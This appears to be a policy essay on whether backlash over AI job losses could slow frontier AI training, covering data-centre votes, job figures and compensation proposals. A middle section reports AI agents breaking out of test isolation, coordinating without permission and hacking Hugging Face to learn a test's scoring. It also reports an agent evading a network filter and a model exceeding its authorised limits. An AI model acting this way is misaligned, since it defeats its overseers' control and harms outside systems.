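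Statewide limits had a mixed record before the election. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Communities then turned to local ballots, according to MultiState. ITPro's *‘A handful of bad actors have done real damage here’* cites a consultant who said that New York imposed the first statewide moratorium in July, and that the governors of New Hampshire, Connecticut and Oregon announced pauses or refusals within one week in September.

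### How much building has slowed

So far the effect on data-centre construction looks small. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at J.P. Morgan Asset Management, called the backlash "more bark than bite, so far" in a note quoted in Asianet Newsable's *The AI Buildout Has A New Problem, And It’s Not Nvidia* (2026). State and local governments had taken more than 400 moratorium actions since January 2026, compared with 45 in the previous three years, yet data-centre capacity under construction grew by nearly 50 per cent in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three projects, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, or about 6 per cent of the 38 gigawatts it expects to come online by 2027.

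The picture is more serious when measured by lost projects. The Week reports that opponents or other obstacles blocked or ended at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Both figures may be right, since a council can refuse one project without passing a ban, and a developer may give up before a vote. Some of those projects would have failed anyway, and a company that loses one site often finds another.

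Brad Gerstner, who invests in AI companies, said on a podcast within hours of the election that 25 to 35 per cent of the next year's American data-centre construction could be at risk. An estimate made that soon is little more than a guess. The Hindustan Times reported that senior leaders at OpenAI discussed whether they would have to lower their expectations for capacity in 2027. Anthropic had already warned investors that moratoriums could delay or prevent sites it needs. Aliaga thinks projects from 2028 onwards are the most exposed, because they have not yet secured permits, power or finance. If she is right, the votes of 2026 will affect models trained near the end of the decade far more than those in training now.

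### Did people vote this way because of jobs?

Local opponents of data centres talked mostly about concerns other than lost jobs. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists the centres' demand for water and electricity, the land they take up and the noise of their cooling systems. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, said in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) that worries about electric bills and the grid were equally strong in Ohio's cities, suburbs and farming areas. In Georgia, the environmental campaigner Brionté McCorkle said dislike of data centres was a proxy for worry about the cost of living. Truthout's *At Least 39 Data Center Measures Will Be on the Ballot* mentions AI replacing workers only among the objections of "some activists".

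But residents' stated complaints may not fully explain their hostility. In a June survey described by The Week, only 8 per cent of people who opposed data centres lived near one, and 63 per cent had a negative view of AI. People who live far away don't hear the noise, though they may still blame data centres for their electricity bills. About a fifth of people in the poll mentioned earlier named job loss as their biggest concern about data centres, so worry about jobs probably accounted for a minority of the opposition, but not a trivial one.

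A data centre also gives people who dislike AI something nearby to oppose. Lila Shroff of The Atlantic, quoted in The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI's advance?*, observed that people who cannot stop Anthropic from distributing its Claude model can still go to a council meeting and object to construction. Several of the factors that keep job politics in the workplace are reversed here. Neighbours have a local target, can use zoning law against it, and can see when they have won.

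Angry residents can also punish officials quickly. In Piqua, Ohio, voters banned data centres by two to one and removed three city commissioners who had approved a project for Meta. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) says that citizens rather than officials introduced more than half of the measures. It also cites a campaign group's estimate that the industry and its allies outspent them by about 100 to 1.

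The reasons behind the votes affect what companies could offer to overturn them. A developer can answer complaints about electricity bills by paying for its own power, and complaints about noise by building further from houses. Amazon and Google have each announced about $1 billion in community investment. If these offers work, construction will resume and training will continue to grow. Someone who opposes a data centre because AI may take her job has less reason to accept such offers, since lower bills and less noise would not protect her job.

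The industry, meanwhile, argues that building data centres creates jobs. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce study, which Aliaga cites, estimates that a 50-megawatt data centre supports more than 5,200 jobs during construction. Organised labour has also backed construction. On 19 November, two weeks after the election, the Senate passed a bill to loosen environmental rules for pipelines and other infrastructure that data centres need, with votes from 14 Democrats and an independent who sits with them. Truthdig, which opposes the bill, reports that the AFL-CIO supported it enthusiastically and recorded how each senator voted. The House has yet to approve the bill.

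## Whether job losses arrive before dangerous capabilities

Sterri and Skjelbred raise the objection to their own plan that angry workers might win a limit on frontier training too late for it to be useful. Many barriers slow automation, but fewer slow the development of more capable models. AI systems could therefore become dangerous long before enough people lose work to cause a revolt.

They reply that companies must keep launching profitable products to attract investment in frontier models. If so, rapid automation should come before any model that threatens human survival because it is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with ours.

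This reply assumes that profits depend on replacing workers, but AI companies can also profit from customers that dismiss no one, such as a law firm that buys AI for all its lawyers. Investors also pay for what they expect to happen, and may wait years for it. Spending on data-centre construction reached a record annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, nearly double the rate a year earlier, according to WSOC-TV's *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026). Sterri and Skjelbred give slow adoption as a reason to speed up automation, but it also suggests that capabilities are advancing faster than jobs are being lost.

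### What the official job figures show

American unemployment was 4 per cent in November 2026, according to Associated Press' *US hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The Tribune's *US nonfarm payrolls rise by 165,000 in October* (2026) reports that it had stayed between 4.1 and 4.3 per cent since March. The rate fell in November because people left the workforce. Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. But hotels, restaurants and bars, where AI does little of the work, cut more than 26,000.

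Monthly job figures are volatile, and the year as a whole looks better. Employers added an average of 70,000 jobs a month in 2026, compared with 9,700 in 2025. Professional and business services, which include many of the office jobs most exposed to AI, added 70,000 in October by the first estimate. The government has since cut its totals for September and October by 78,000, so the sector's figure may have shrunk too.

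So far, the AI boom has created jobs for builders and factory workers, though Sterri and Skjelbred expect investment to lead to automation and then anger. Factories lost 113,000 jobs in 2025 and added 101,000 in the first ten months of 2026. Over the same periods, construction firms lost 4,000 and then added 95,000. WSOC-TV attributes the gains partly to data-centre construction.

The unemployment rate could miss some of AI's effects. Fewer people are competing for work because of retirements and President Trump's immigration crackdown, so unemployment can stay low even when employers hire very few people. A graduate who gives up looking for work or takes a job in a bar doesn't count as unemployed.

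### The gap among young workers

The best evidence that AI has already reduced employment is about people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, reports that a version from November 2025 put the relative decline at 16 per cent and found no similar change among older workers. Sterri and Skjelbred cite the 2025 version as a sign that automation has begun.

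A 19 per cent gap measures how far employment in exposed occupations has fallen behind employment among peers, not the share of workers who lost their jobs. If employment fell from 100 to 89 in exposed occupations and rose from 100 to 110 among peers, the gap would be 19 per cent, although only 11 per cent of the jobs in exposed occupations had gone. Employers can also create such a gap without dismissing anyone, by not replacing junior staff who leave or are promoted.

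Researchers dispute how much of young workers' trouble finding jobs comes from AI. Free Systems points out that unemployment among recent graduates rose above the rate for all workers in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT. It cites Will Raderman and the Yale Budget Lab, who date the start of the decline to before the AI boom, and suggests that the large increase in graduates after 2010 is a more likely cause. Employers also hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, and those that hired too many people may have cut back on junior staff first.

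These explanations fit the general weakness in graduate hiring better than a gap between exposed and less exposed occupations. They could still explain part of that gap if the exposed occupations are the ones graduates usually enter, or the ones that overhired after the pandemic. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but how much cannot be determined from the evidence.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would barely raise national unemployment. Suppose there would otherwise be two million young workers in the most exposed occupations. A 19 per cent shortfall would be 380,000 people. If all of them were unemployed, the national rate would be about 0.2 percentage points higher.

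### Why employers' layoff announcements mislead

Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of the job cuts they announced in November, or 28 per cent, according to the German-language report *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026). That brought the number of cuts blamed on AI for the year to 142,393, about a fifth of all announced cuts. In October they had blamed AI for only 1,265, Cameron reports. This nearly seventeenfold jump mostly reflects when employers chose to make announcements, since AI's ability to replace workers did not grow that much in a month.

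Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which compiles these figures, counts planned cuts, some of which employers may carry out over years or not at all. For example, Procter & Gamble said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). Challenger also relies on employers' own explanations for the cuts. Challenger and the data company Lightcast want employers who cite AI to name the work it changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

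The count can also be too low, because it misses employers that stop hiring without laying anyone off. Total announced cuts fell by 41 per cent from the first eleven months of 2025 to the same months of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a wave of AI layoffs, but neither figure would show a decline in junior hiring.

The spread of AI-attributed job cuts to more industries in November may matter more than the total. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that consumer-goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, more than in any other month on record, including during the 2008 financial crisis. They employ many people to process documents, so their layoffs are among the first places to look for signs that AI is replacing office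 staff on a large scale.

Cameron reports that Goldman Sachs economists said in their 2027 outlook, published in November, that an "AI-driven layoff wave" had not yet come. They expected both hiring and firing to stay low through 2027, and AI to displace more workers in later years. They also warned that AI's full effects might not become apparent until a recession. In past recessions, employers cut routine jobs sharply, especially after productivity booms, and those jobs did not come back.

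### What the newest models can already do

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, of which Critical is the highest. In February 2026 it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. On 1 September it said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical (*Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI's 2025 rules reserved that level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September but restricted the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

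By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, between 11 and 13 July, while taking part in a hacking test. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

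Biological and chemical weapons appear to be further off, at least by Anthropic's standards. In June, Anthropic said in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic both set that threshold and assessed its own model against it.

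None of this shows that an AI system could end human control. To do that, a system would have to keep running while its developers and governments tried to stop it, probably by finding its own computing power and surviving attempts to shut it down. The agents in July coordinated without permission and broke into computers outside the test, but they were after a test score, and OpenAI contained them once it knew what they had done. Less reassuringly, OpenAI took until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, to work out that its own agents were probably responsible.

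The objection that job losses come too late is therefore right about some dangers and untested for others. A model with expert hacking skills has arrived while unemployment is close to 4 per cent, so anger over lost jobs could not have prevented it. Sterri and Skjelbred's reply is about misaligned models that threaten human survival, and there is no sign of one yet. Their prediction could still come true, but some of the capabilities that worry advocates concerned about misuse have already arrived before widespread job losses.

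### Why companies slowed down

Between August and November 2026, AI companies slowed some of their own work. The reasons they gave were about security and control.

- OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task, for two weeks on its latest models. It announced this on 18 August, after the Hugging Face attack, and held back its largest planned run of this training until 28 August.
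- Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.
- In late September OpenAI paused most work in which its most capable models used tools. Press Trust of India (2026) reported that an agent in training had got round a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government sites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.
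- OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters (2026).
- On 30 November Amodei set out Anthropic's 14-day wait, which is meant to give people more time to check models that improve other models.

Job losses are not among these reasons. Amodei predicted heavy losses of entry-level office jobs but did not propose speed limits until long afterward. Companies may have privately worried about public anger over jobs, but they had more immediate reasons to stop, since their own agents were breaking into other people's computers.

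Accidents that were far from catastrophic caused these slowdowns, without a ban or a labour movement. The slowdowns were brief, and the companies could end them whenever they chose. The table lists them alongside the job figures.

| 2026 | Jobs | Capabilities and incidents | Slowdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Unemployment between 4.1 and 4.3 per cent from March | First OpenAI model treated as High in cybersecurity; Mythos 5 judged below CB-2 | – |
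| July and August | Same range; 19 per cent gap among young workers reported | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training |
| September and October | Unemployment 4.1 per cent in October; 1,265 cuts blamed on AI that month | GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical in cybersecurity | OpenAI pauses more work and shelves a release |
| November | Unemployment 4.0 per cent; 20,992 cuts blamed on AI | – | Anthropic announces its 14-day wait |

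### Would two more points of unemployment start a backlash?

In May 2026 Free Systems predicted that a real populist backlash would begin if unemployment rose by at least two percentage points and the public had a clear story that AI was to blame. A two-point rise from November's rate would bring unemployment to 6 per cent. October's 7.1 million unemployed people were 4.1 per cent of the labour force, which implies a labour force of about 173 million. At that size, a two-point rise would add about 3.5 million unemployed people, and a 6 per cent rate would mean roughly 10.4 million in total.

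The cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first eleven months of 2026 come to less than a tenth of a percentage point. At that pace, job losses would take about 22 years to reach the threshold of 3.5 million, even if nobody who lost a job found another. They may well speed up, but they would have to do so enormously to reach the threshold before the 2028 election.

The two-point figure comes from research on elections. Recent estimates suggest that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. Trump would have lost in 2024 if his share of the vote had been two points lower. Free Systems calls the threshold arbitrary and admits to speculating. Most of the data come from times when unemployment rose as growth fell, whereas AI might put people out of work during a boom. Voters might then be more forgiving because the economy was growing, or angrier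 because others were getting rich.

A larger gap in the reasoning is that a two-point swing can change who is president without showing what voters want the new president to do. They might elect a Democrat who promises longer unemployment benefits but doesn't restrict frontier training.

The second condition, a clear story about AI, could be harder to meet than the first. Unemployment usually jumps in a recession, when voters have other explanations for job losses. In December 2026 inflation was high, the Federal Reserve was expected to raise interest rates, and many employers had complained about Trump's trade policies the year before. If a recession followed, employers might automate jobs, as Goldman Sachs expects, while voters blamed the Fed or the president. Free Systems notes that nobody can yet measure precisely how much unemployment AI causes, so each side could choose the explanation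 it preferred.

### Can fear of job losses come first?

Free Systems defines a backlash as concrete demands for punitive policies, and in May it saw none close to succeeding. No more than 1 per cent of people in an April Fox News poll named AI as the country's most important issue. The state bills on work that Free Systems collected were modest, and mostly limited how employers could monitor workers or make automated decisions about them. It also said no bill contained radical measures against mass displacement, although Sanders's March data-centre bill would have made preventing displacement a condition for new construction.

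Since then, Sanders and Casar have proposed prison terms for building superintelligence, and voters have rejected data centres almost everywhere they could vote on them. This looks like a backlash by Free Systems' definition, and it happened while unemployment was about 4 per cent. But the proposal was largely a response to rogue agents, and the votes were largely about electricity bills, so they don't refute the prediction about jobs. They do suggest that a backlash against AI can start before job losses.

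Sterri and Skjelbred allow that "rational expectations" of automation could mobilise workers before the losses come. This would make opposition more likely to arrive before dangerous capabilities, because people can expect to lose their jobs years in advance. Hollywood's writers went on strike over AI in 2023, when it had replaced few if any of them, but they already had a union, a contract about to expire and an employer to strike against.

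Most workers lack those advantages, and their worries are more diffuse. Cameron reports that in an October survey by the financial company TIAA, 40 per cent of people, and 51 per cent of Generation Z, said that AI in the workplace threatened their retirement plans. Someone with that worry may save more or change careers instead of joining a campaign. In the experiments, reading that automation was near barely changed people's policy views. Some workers may see no point in retraining, a reaction that Sterri and Skjelbred call anticipatory helplessness, and they could also give up on politics.

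Job losses people see around them may matter more than forecasts or national figures. Free Systems cites research by Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg, who argue that voters judge the national economy partly by what happens to people like themselves. The parents of an unemployed law graduate may react even if their own jobs are safe. So the 19 per cent gap among young workers could have political effects well before unemployment reaches 6 per cent, if families blame AI for it.

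### How fast and slow forecasts change the order

Tawil traces much of the disagreement about AI and work to two questions: how quickly AI will improve and how much obstacles will slow its adoption, and how many new jobs it will create and how soon. If new jobs replace the old ones quickly enough, widespread anger may never come. Otherwise, whether job losses or dangerous models come first depends largely on how fast AI improves and is adopted.

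| | Employers adopt AI quickly | Employers adopt AI slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities improve quickly | Job losses and dangerous models arrive close together | Dangerous models arrive first |
| Capabilities improve slowly | Job losses arrive first | Job losses are gradual, and mass anger may never come |

The people Tawil calls "alarmed" expect fast progress, fast adoption and too few new jobs to make up for the losses. They point to tests such as OpenAI's GDPval, whose tasks take professionals about seven hours on average. Expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as good as or better than a human's 83 per cent of the time. If employers act on results like that, AI could replace a large share of office workers within about a decade. That would give workers a clear reason to revolt, but the same progress would bring dangerous models closer.

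The "patient" group expects AI to take decades to spread through the economy, partly because they think its abilities will improve more slowly. In a test of freelance projects that would take a person several days, the best system had matched human quality on only about 4 per cent by March 2026. Even a model that is right 99 per cent of the time may need someone to check all its work, which limits the savings. If they are right, there is more time to prevent a catastrophe. But Sterri and Skjelbred think gradual job losses will not unite workers.

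Their plan works best if employers quickly adopt models that can replace staff but are not yet dangerous. So far, 2026 looks more like the opposite, with models' hacking ability rising fast and little sign of workers being displaced outside entry-level jobs. Resistance to AI could hurt the plan further by delaying job losses. In an analysis that Cameron cites, Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek describe a future in which regulation and public scepticism slow adoption and keep the effects on jobs manageable. Developers could keep building stronger models in that future, while fewer workers would have a reason to demand that they stop.

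Forecasts with dates also suggest that dangerous capabilities may come first, though they come from different people answering different questions. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected unemployment of around 5 per cent, according to Free Systems. Even if AI advanced rapidly, they expected 6 per cent in 2030, roughly at the two-point threshold. The Decoder (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a roughly 60 per cent chance that AI will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. If both forecasts are right, AI may be improving itself before unemployment is high enough for the backlash that Free Systems predicts.

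Clark works for a company that benefits when people believe its technology is powerful, and other forecasters expect much slower progress. The median expert in a separate Forecasting Research Institute survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The survey's definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Arrival in 2050 would leave two decades for job losses to build up and voters to respond.

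Job losses would also have to come well before dangerous capabilities, because laws take time. New York's RAISE Act mostly requires disclosure, yet it takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it. A limit on AI training would face far more opposition, and an international limit would also need years of negotiation.

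## Whether income support reduces the demand to restrict AI

If anger over lost jobs grows, politicians may try income support first, because a government can send out cheques within weeks, while an international limit on AI training would take years to negotiate. Scholars of trade politics have long argued that people accept an economic change more readily when the state insures them against the losses it causes, an idea known as the compensation hypothesis.

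Suppose cheaper imports save a country's shoppers $10 billion a year and cost its furniture workers $4 billion in wages. The government could tax the shoppers $4 billion to replace those wages. The shoppers would still be $6 billion better off, and the workers would have less reason to campaign for a tariff. In the 1990s, the economist Dani Rodrik found that countries that trade more tend to have larger governments, which fits the idea that voters want insurance in return for accepting open markets.

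If the same is true of AI, helping workers could weaken a movement against frontier training. Sterri and Skjelbred accept this uncomfortable conclusion and point out that other movements have faced the same choice. Socialists had to decide whether to oppose reforms that improved workers' lives but might also reconcile them to capitalism. People who want to abolish animal farming face a similar choice over rules that make farms less cruel.

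### Trade layoffs and votes for the president

The most relevant test comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme that offered training and income support to people who had lost jobs to foreign competition. Workers could claim it only after officials certified that trade had caused their layoffs. Yotam Margalit's *Costly Jobs* (2011) used eight years of data on individual plants to compare trade layoffs with changes in the president's share of the local vote.

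Voters punished the president more for jobs lost to foreign competition, especially offshoring, than for other job losses. But between 2000 and 2004, trade layoffs reduced the president's vote less in areas where officials had certified more of the affected workers for help. Those areas may also have differed in other ways, such as having unions that helped members apply.

This supports the compensation hypothesis, but a voter could forgive George W. Bush and still want fewer imports. The United States ran the programme throughout the surge in Chinese goods, yet import competition still made members of Congress more likely to back protectionist bills. The aid may have been too small to prevent that, or aid may reduce anger at whoever is in office without changing what people want done about trade.

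### What people who fear AI want

In its 2024 Risks that Matter survey, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked more than 27,000 people in 27 countries how likely an AI tool was to take over their job or job opportunities within five years. About 35 per cent thought it likely, with little difference between graduates and people who had left school early. The share was around 20 per cent in Estonia and Austria and more than half in South Korea and Turkey.

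The table compares support for four policies among people who did and did not expect AI to replace them, after adjusting for age, sex, education, income and job security.

| Policy | People who fear replacement | People who do not |
|---|---:|---:|
| Robot tax | About 60% | About 47% |
| Basic income | About 55% | About 50% |
| Retraining | About 53% | More than 60% |
| Unemployment benefits | Nearly half | Slightly fewer |

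Fear of AI is most strongly associated with support for a robot tax, which makes it more expensive to replace people with machines. People who fear AI more also tend to support retraining less, perhaps because retraining takes a long time to help and worried workers need help soon.

The survey also allows a rough test of Sterri and Skjelbred's conclusion. In countries that spend more on welfare, workers who fear AI were less keen to expand unemployment benefits or introduce a basic income, presumably because they already had decent benefits. But they wanted robot taxes just as much as fearful workers did where welfare spending is lower. If generous welfare weakened the demand for restriction, they should have wanted those taxes less.

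This is encouraging for safety advocates who want to both support workers and recruit them. But the countries differ in many ways besides welfare spending, and a single survey can't show what would happen if one of them raised its benefits. Support for a robot tax is also an ambiguous measure of the demand for restriction, because the tax raises money as well as discouraging automation.

People who thought that many claimants didn't deserve their benefits tended to favour robot taxes and retraining, and to oppose basic income and higher unemployment benefits. Raising benefits is therefore unlikely to make them drop their demand for a robot tax.

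Magistro and colleagues also asked the 6,000 Americans and Canadians in their experiment to judge policies for dealing with job losses from AI or offshoring. According to Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*, supporters of every party ranked retraining first, regulatory oversight second and a larger safety net third.

Retraining is therefore popular with the general public but less so with the people who most expect to need it. A politician who offered training grants might satisfy most voters but leave the most frightened workers just as angry. Magistro also says that people disagree about what retraining means. Training an accountant to use AI gives AI companies another customer, unlike training her to be a nurse.

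### Half of the AI industry for the public

Sanders has proposed the largest payment. His bill would require AI companies with annual AI revenue of at least $200 million to make a one-time transfer of half their shares to a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund. Fortune (2026) reports that he estimates the fund would be worth $7 trillion and pay every American about $1,000 a year. New companies would transfer shares when they grew large enough, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*.

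Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Congress could spend 5 per cent of the average market value of the fund's shares each year, but the fund could never sell them. Companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI operations so that the tax applied only to AI.

Sanders said the yearly payments would have to come from the companies' dividends, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. Relying on dividends is a serious weakness. If half the companies' shares are worth $7 trillion, a 5 per cent dividend on all $14 trillion would cost the companies $700 billion a year. Alphabet's annual revenue is about $470 billion, according to Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that OpenAI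 and Anthropic were both losing money when Sanders introduced the bill in June.

TAG24 gives the bill almost no chance of passing, but other politicians also like the idea of public shares. Garekar (2026) reported in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* that Trump was preparing that month to discuss government stakes with the heads of AI companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into savings accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. The children's accounts would give parents a reason to want high share prices but wouldn't help them pay the rent after a layoff.

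### Taxes and unemployment insurance

CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes two other bills that would tax AI companies and spend the money on people who lose work. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona wants a tax on AI use, a 5 per cent tax on digital advertising revenue and a 50 per cent tax on excess profits, partly to pay for retraining. Casar, who co-sponsored the superintelligence ban, and two other House Democrats would tax AI companies by the token, the small piece of text that a language model processes. The rate would rise with unemployment, and the money would be spent on creating jobs.

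Casar's tax comes closest to both compensating workers and slowing AI. If AI put many people out of work, it would become more expensive to use without Congress having to vote again. But like workplace rules, the tax would slow training only by reducing what developers earn.

Unemployment insurance would help the people who lose most. It replaces part of a worker's wage for up to 26 weeks in most states, but only about one in four unemployed Americans receives it, according to the Common Dreams opinion article *AI Is Changing Work*. In some states, fewer than 13 per cent do. Because it reaches so few unemployed people, it can't be doing much to reduce their anger.

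*A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, the first brief in a series from the Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups, proposes expanding unemployment insurance. It calls for larger, longer-lasting benefits, common rules on who qualifies, and incentives for employers to stop obstructing claims. It also expresses doubt about a separate programme for people who lose jobs to AI, since officials would have to decide who qualified and Congress would have to keep renewing it. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* shares that doubt, because nobody yet knows which workers will need help.

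Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon has introduced a bill that would double the maximum duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if unemployment reached 8.5 per cent. Unemployment was 4 per cent in November 2026, and Free Systems predicts that a backlash would start at about 6 per cent. The full extension would therefore come too late to prevent that backlash, though it could still shorten it.

### What the AI companies have offered

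OpenAI's industrial policy paper of April 2026 suggested a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a robot tax, and a public wealth fund that AI companies would help start, according to Free Systems. Sanders's staff had proposed the shorter week and the robot tax six months earlier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared the package to the New Deal and has pitched public ownership to Trump. In October 2025 Anthropic raised the ideas of sovereign wealth funds, taxes on computing power, and an aid programme modelled on Trade Adjustment Assistance. In June 2026 it published a framework that matches policies to economic scenarios, according to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026).

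FedScoop's *Amid AI boom, Senate Democrats eye agency-led push to protect workers* reports that both companies also endorsed a much smaller bill, which would authorise $160 million in education grants and $90 million for training workers. The total, $250 million, is less than a dollar for each American. Sanders's fund would pay out 1,400 times as much every year. Companies can sincerely favour a wealth fund and still expect to be asked for much less.

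| Proposal | Who would get the money | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | Everyone | Higher AI share prices |
| Kelly's taxes | Displaced workers, among others | More AI use and higher profits |
| Casar's token tax | People in newly created jobs | More AI use and higher unemployment |
| Wyden's bill | Unemployed people | Higher unemployment |
| Economic Policy Institute's plan | Unemployed people | Wider eligibility and larger benefits |

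None of these proposals had become law by late October 2026. The World Journal's *擔心AI讓大批勞工丟工作 民主黨參議員提案擴大失業保險*, relaying a New York Times report, said that even the bipartisan bill on reporting AI layoffs had stalled because most Republicans shared Trump's hands-off approach. Congress has passed neither training limits nor compensation, so American workers have not yet had to choose between them.

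### How a dividend could change what voters want

Public ownership could calm people who have lost their jobs and give everyone else a financial reason to oppose a training limit.

A simple example shows how much money could be involved. Assume that:

- the fund is worth $7 trillion, as Sanders estimates
- it pays out 5 per cent of its value each year
- 350 million people share the money equally, which is slightly more than the US population
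- the companies can afford the dividends.

The fund would then pay out $350 billion a year, or $1,000 a person. A limit on frontier training would probably lower AI companies' share prices, since investors are paying largely for what future models might earn. The table is based on the assumptions that a limit would halve the value of the shares and that, without a limit, their value would triple over some years.

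| Invented outcome | Value of the fund | Yearly payment per person | Family of four |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At the start | $7 trillion | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Training limit halves share prices | $3.5 trillion | $500 | $2,000 |
| No limit, and share prices triple | $21 trillion | $3,000 | $12,000 |

At the start, a family would lose $2,000 a year by supporting the limit. A family that expected share prices to triple would be giving up $10,000 a year. Many parents would still give up that much to avoid a catastrophe they believed in, but only about a third of Americans see a high risk of extinction. Opponents could tell every voter how many dollars the limit would take from them, and supporters could only answer that it might prevent a danger.

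The same $1,000 would replace less than 2 per cent of the pay of someone who had lost a $60,000 job, and her neighbours who still had work would get just as much. A small equal dividend could therefore leave people who lost their jobs angry while giving the majority a reason to vote against them. Unemployment insurance, by contrast, pays the people who lose work and gives the majority no stake in AI share prices.

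Owners of AI shares may also profit directly from displacement. Truthdig reports that Anthropic implied in its stock market listing filing that its market could reach $40 trillion a year, a figure it based largely on the pay of the world's knowledge workers. If AI companies earn their money by replacing these workers, part of each citizen's dividend would come from wages that employers no longer paid.

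Taxes on AI create a similar dependence. If Kelly's taxes paid for retraining in every state, a limit that reduced AI companies' sales would also cut the training budget, so colleges that ran the courses might lobby against the limit.

Sanders intends public ownership to restrain the companies. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people", according to the bill's summary (quoted in Newsday, 2026). If every share carried one vote, half the shares would be enough to block a dangerous training run without any new law. But a president who wanted superintelligence could nominate people who agreed with him, and a commission that blocked the run might have to justify smaller cheques to the public.

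This conflict of interest would be weaker if AI companies paid a tax in cash and the government invested the money across the whole economy, because the public would then depend less on AI growth. Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds no more than 10 per cent of any company, so no single firm's success matters much to it. Sanders's fund could not spread its investments in this way because it could not sell its AI shares.

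No one knows how strongly any of this would affect votes, because no American has yet received an AI dividend. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since the early 1980s, including $1,000 each in 2025. But Alaskans have little reason to fear that oil will replace them at work, so their experience may not show how people would respond to an AI dividend.

### Why money might not satisfy people

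Free Systems argues that offers from AI companies are unlikely to calm anyone. It says Americans won the New Deal through strikes and pressure from populists such as Senator Huey Long, and that an offer the companies write before workers have organised is only an opening bid, which workers could accept before asking for more. It predicts that workers will demand bans on AI in certain sectors, a right to refuse automation, much higher taxes and action against the largest AI companies. Most of these measures would not restrict frontier training.

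The New Deal also gives some support to the compensation hypothesis. President Roosevelt acted under the threat of more radical plans, which never became law, including Long's cap on personal fortunes. Reform that people had fought for may have reduced the demand for anything stronger. If so, the companies' offers could do more to reduce the demand to restrict AI once workers have forced the companies to improve them.

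Free Systems suggests commitments that take effect automatically, such as a promise to share profits if unemployment reaches a set level. Workers would then not have to trust companies to share profits voluntarily after the layoffs. But the companies would have a reason to dispute whether AI had caused the unemployment. Casar's and Wyden's bills avoid that dispute by using the overall unemployment rate.

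Money also can't replace everything a job provides. Brookings says that some proposals would replace income for a time, but not the purpose, dignity and social connection of work. An opinion article in Mint, *A universal basic income won't solve the AI unemployment problem*, calls a basic income "profoundly inadequate". A lawyer who goes onto income support loses pay, job benefits and a predictable income at once, and would probably mind the loss of standing too. This may be why seeing AI do one's own work affected support for regulation but not for redistribution in the unpublished video experiment.

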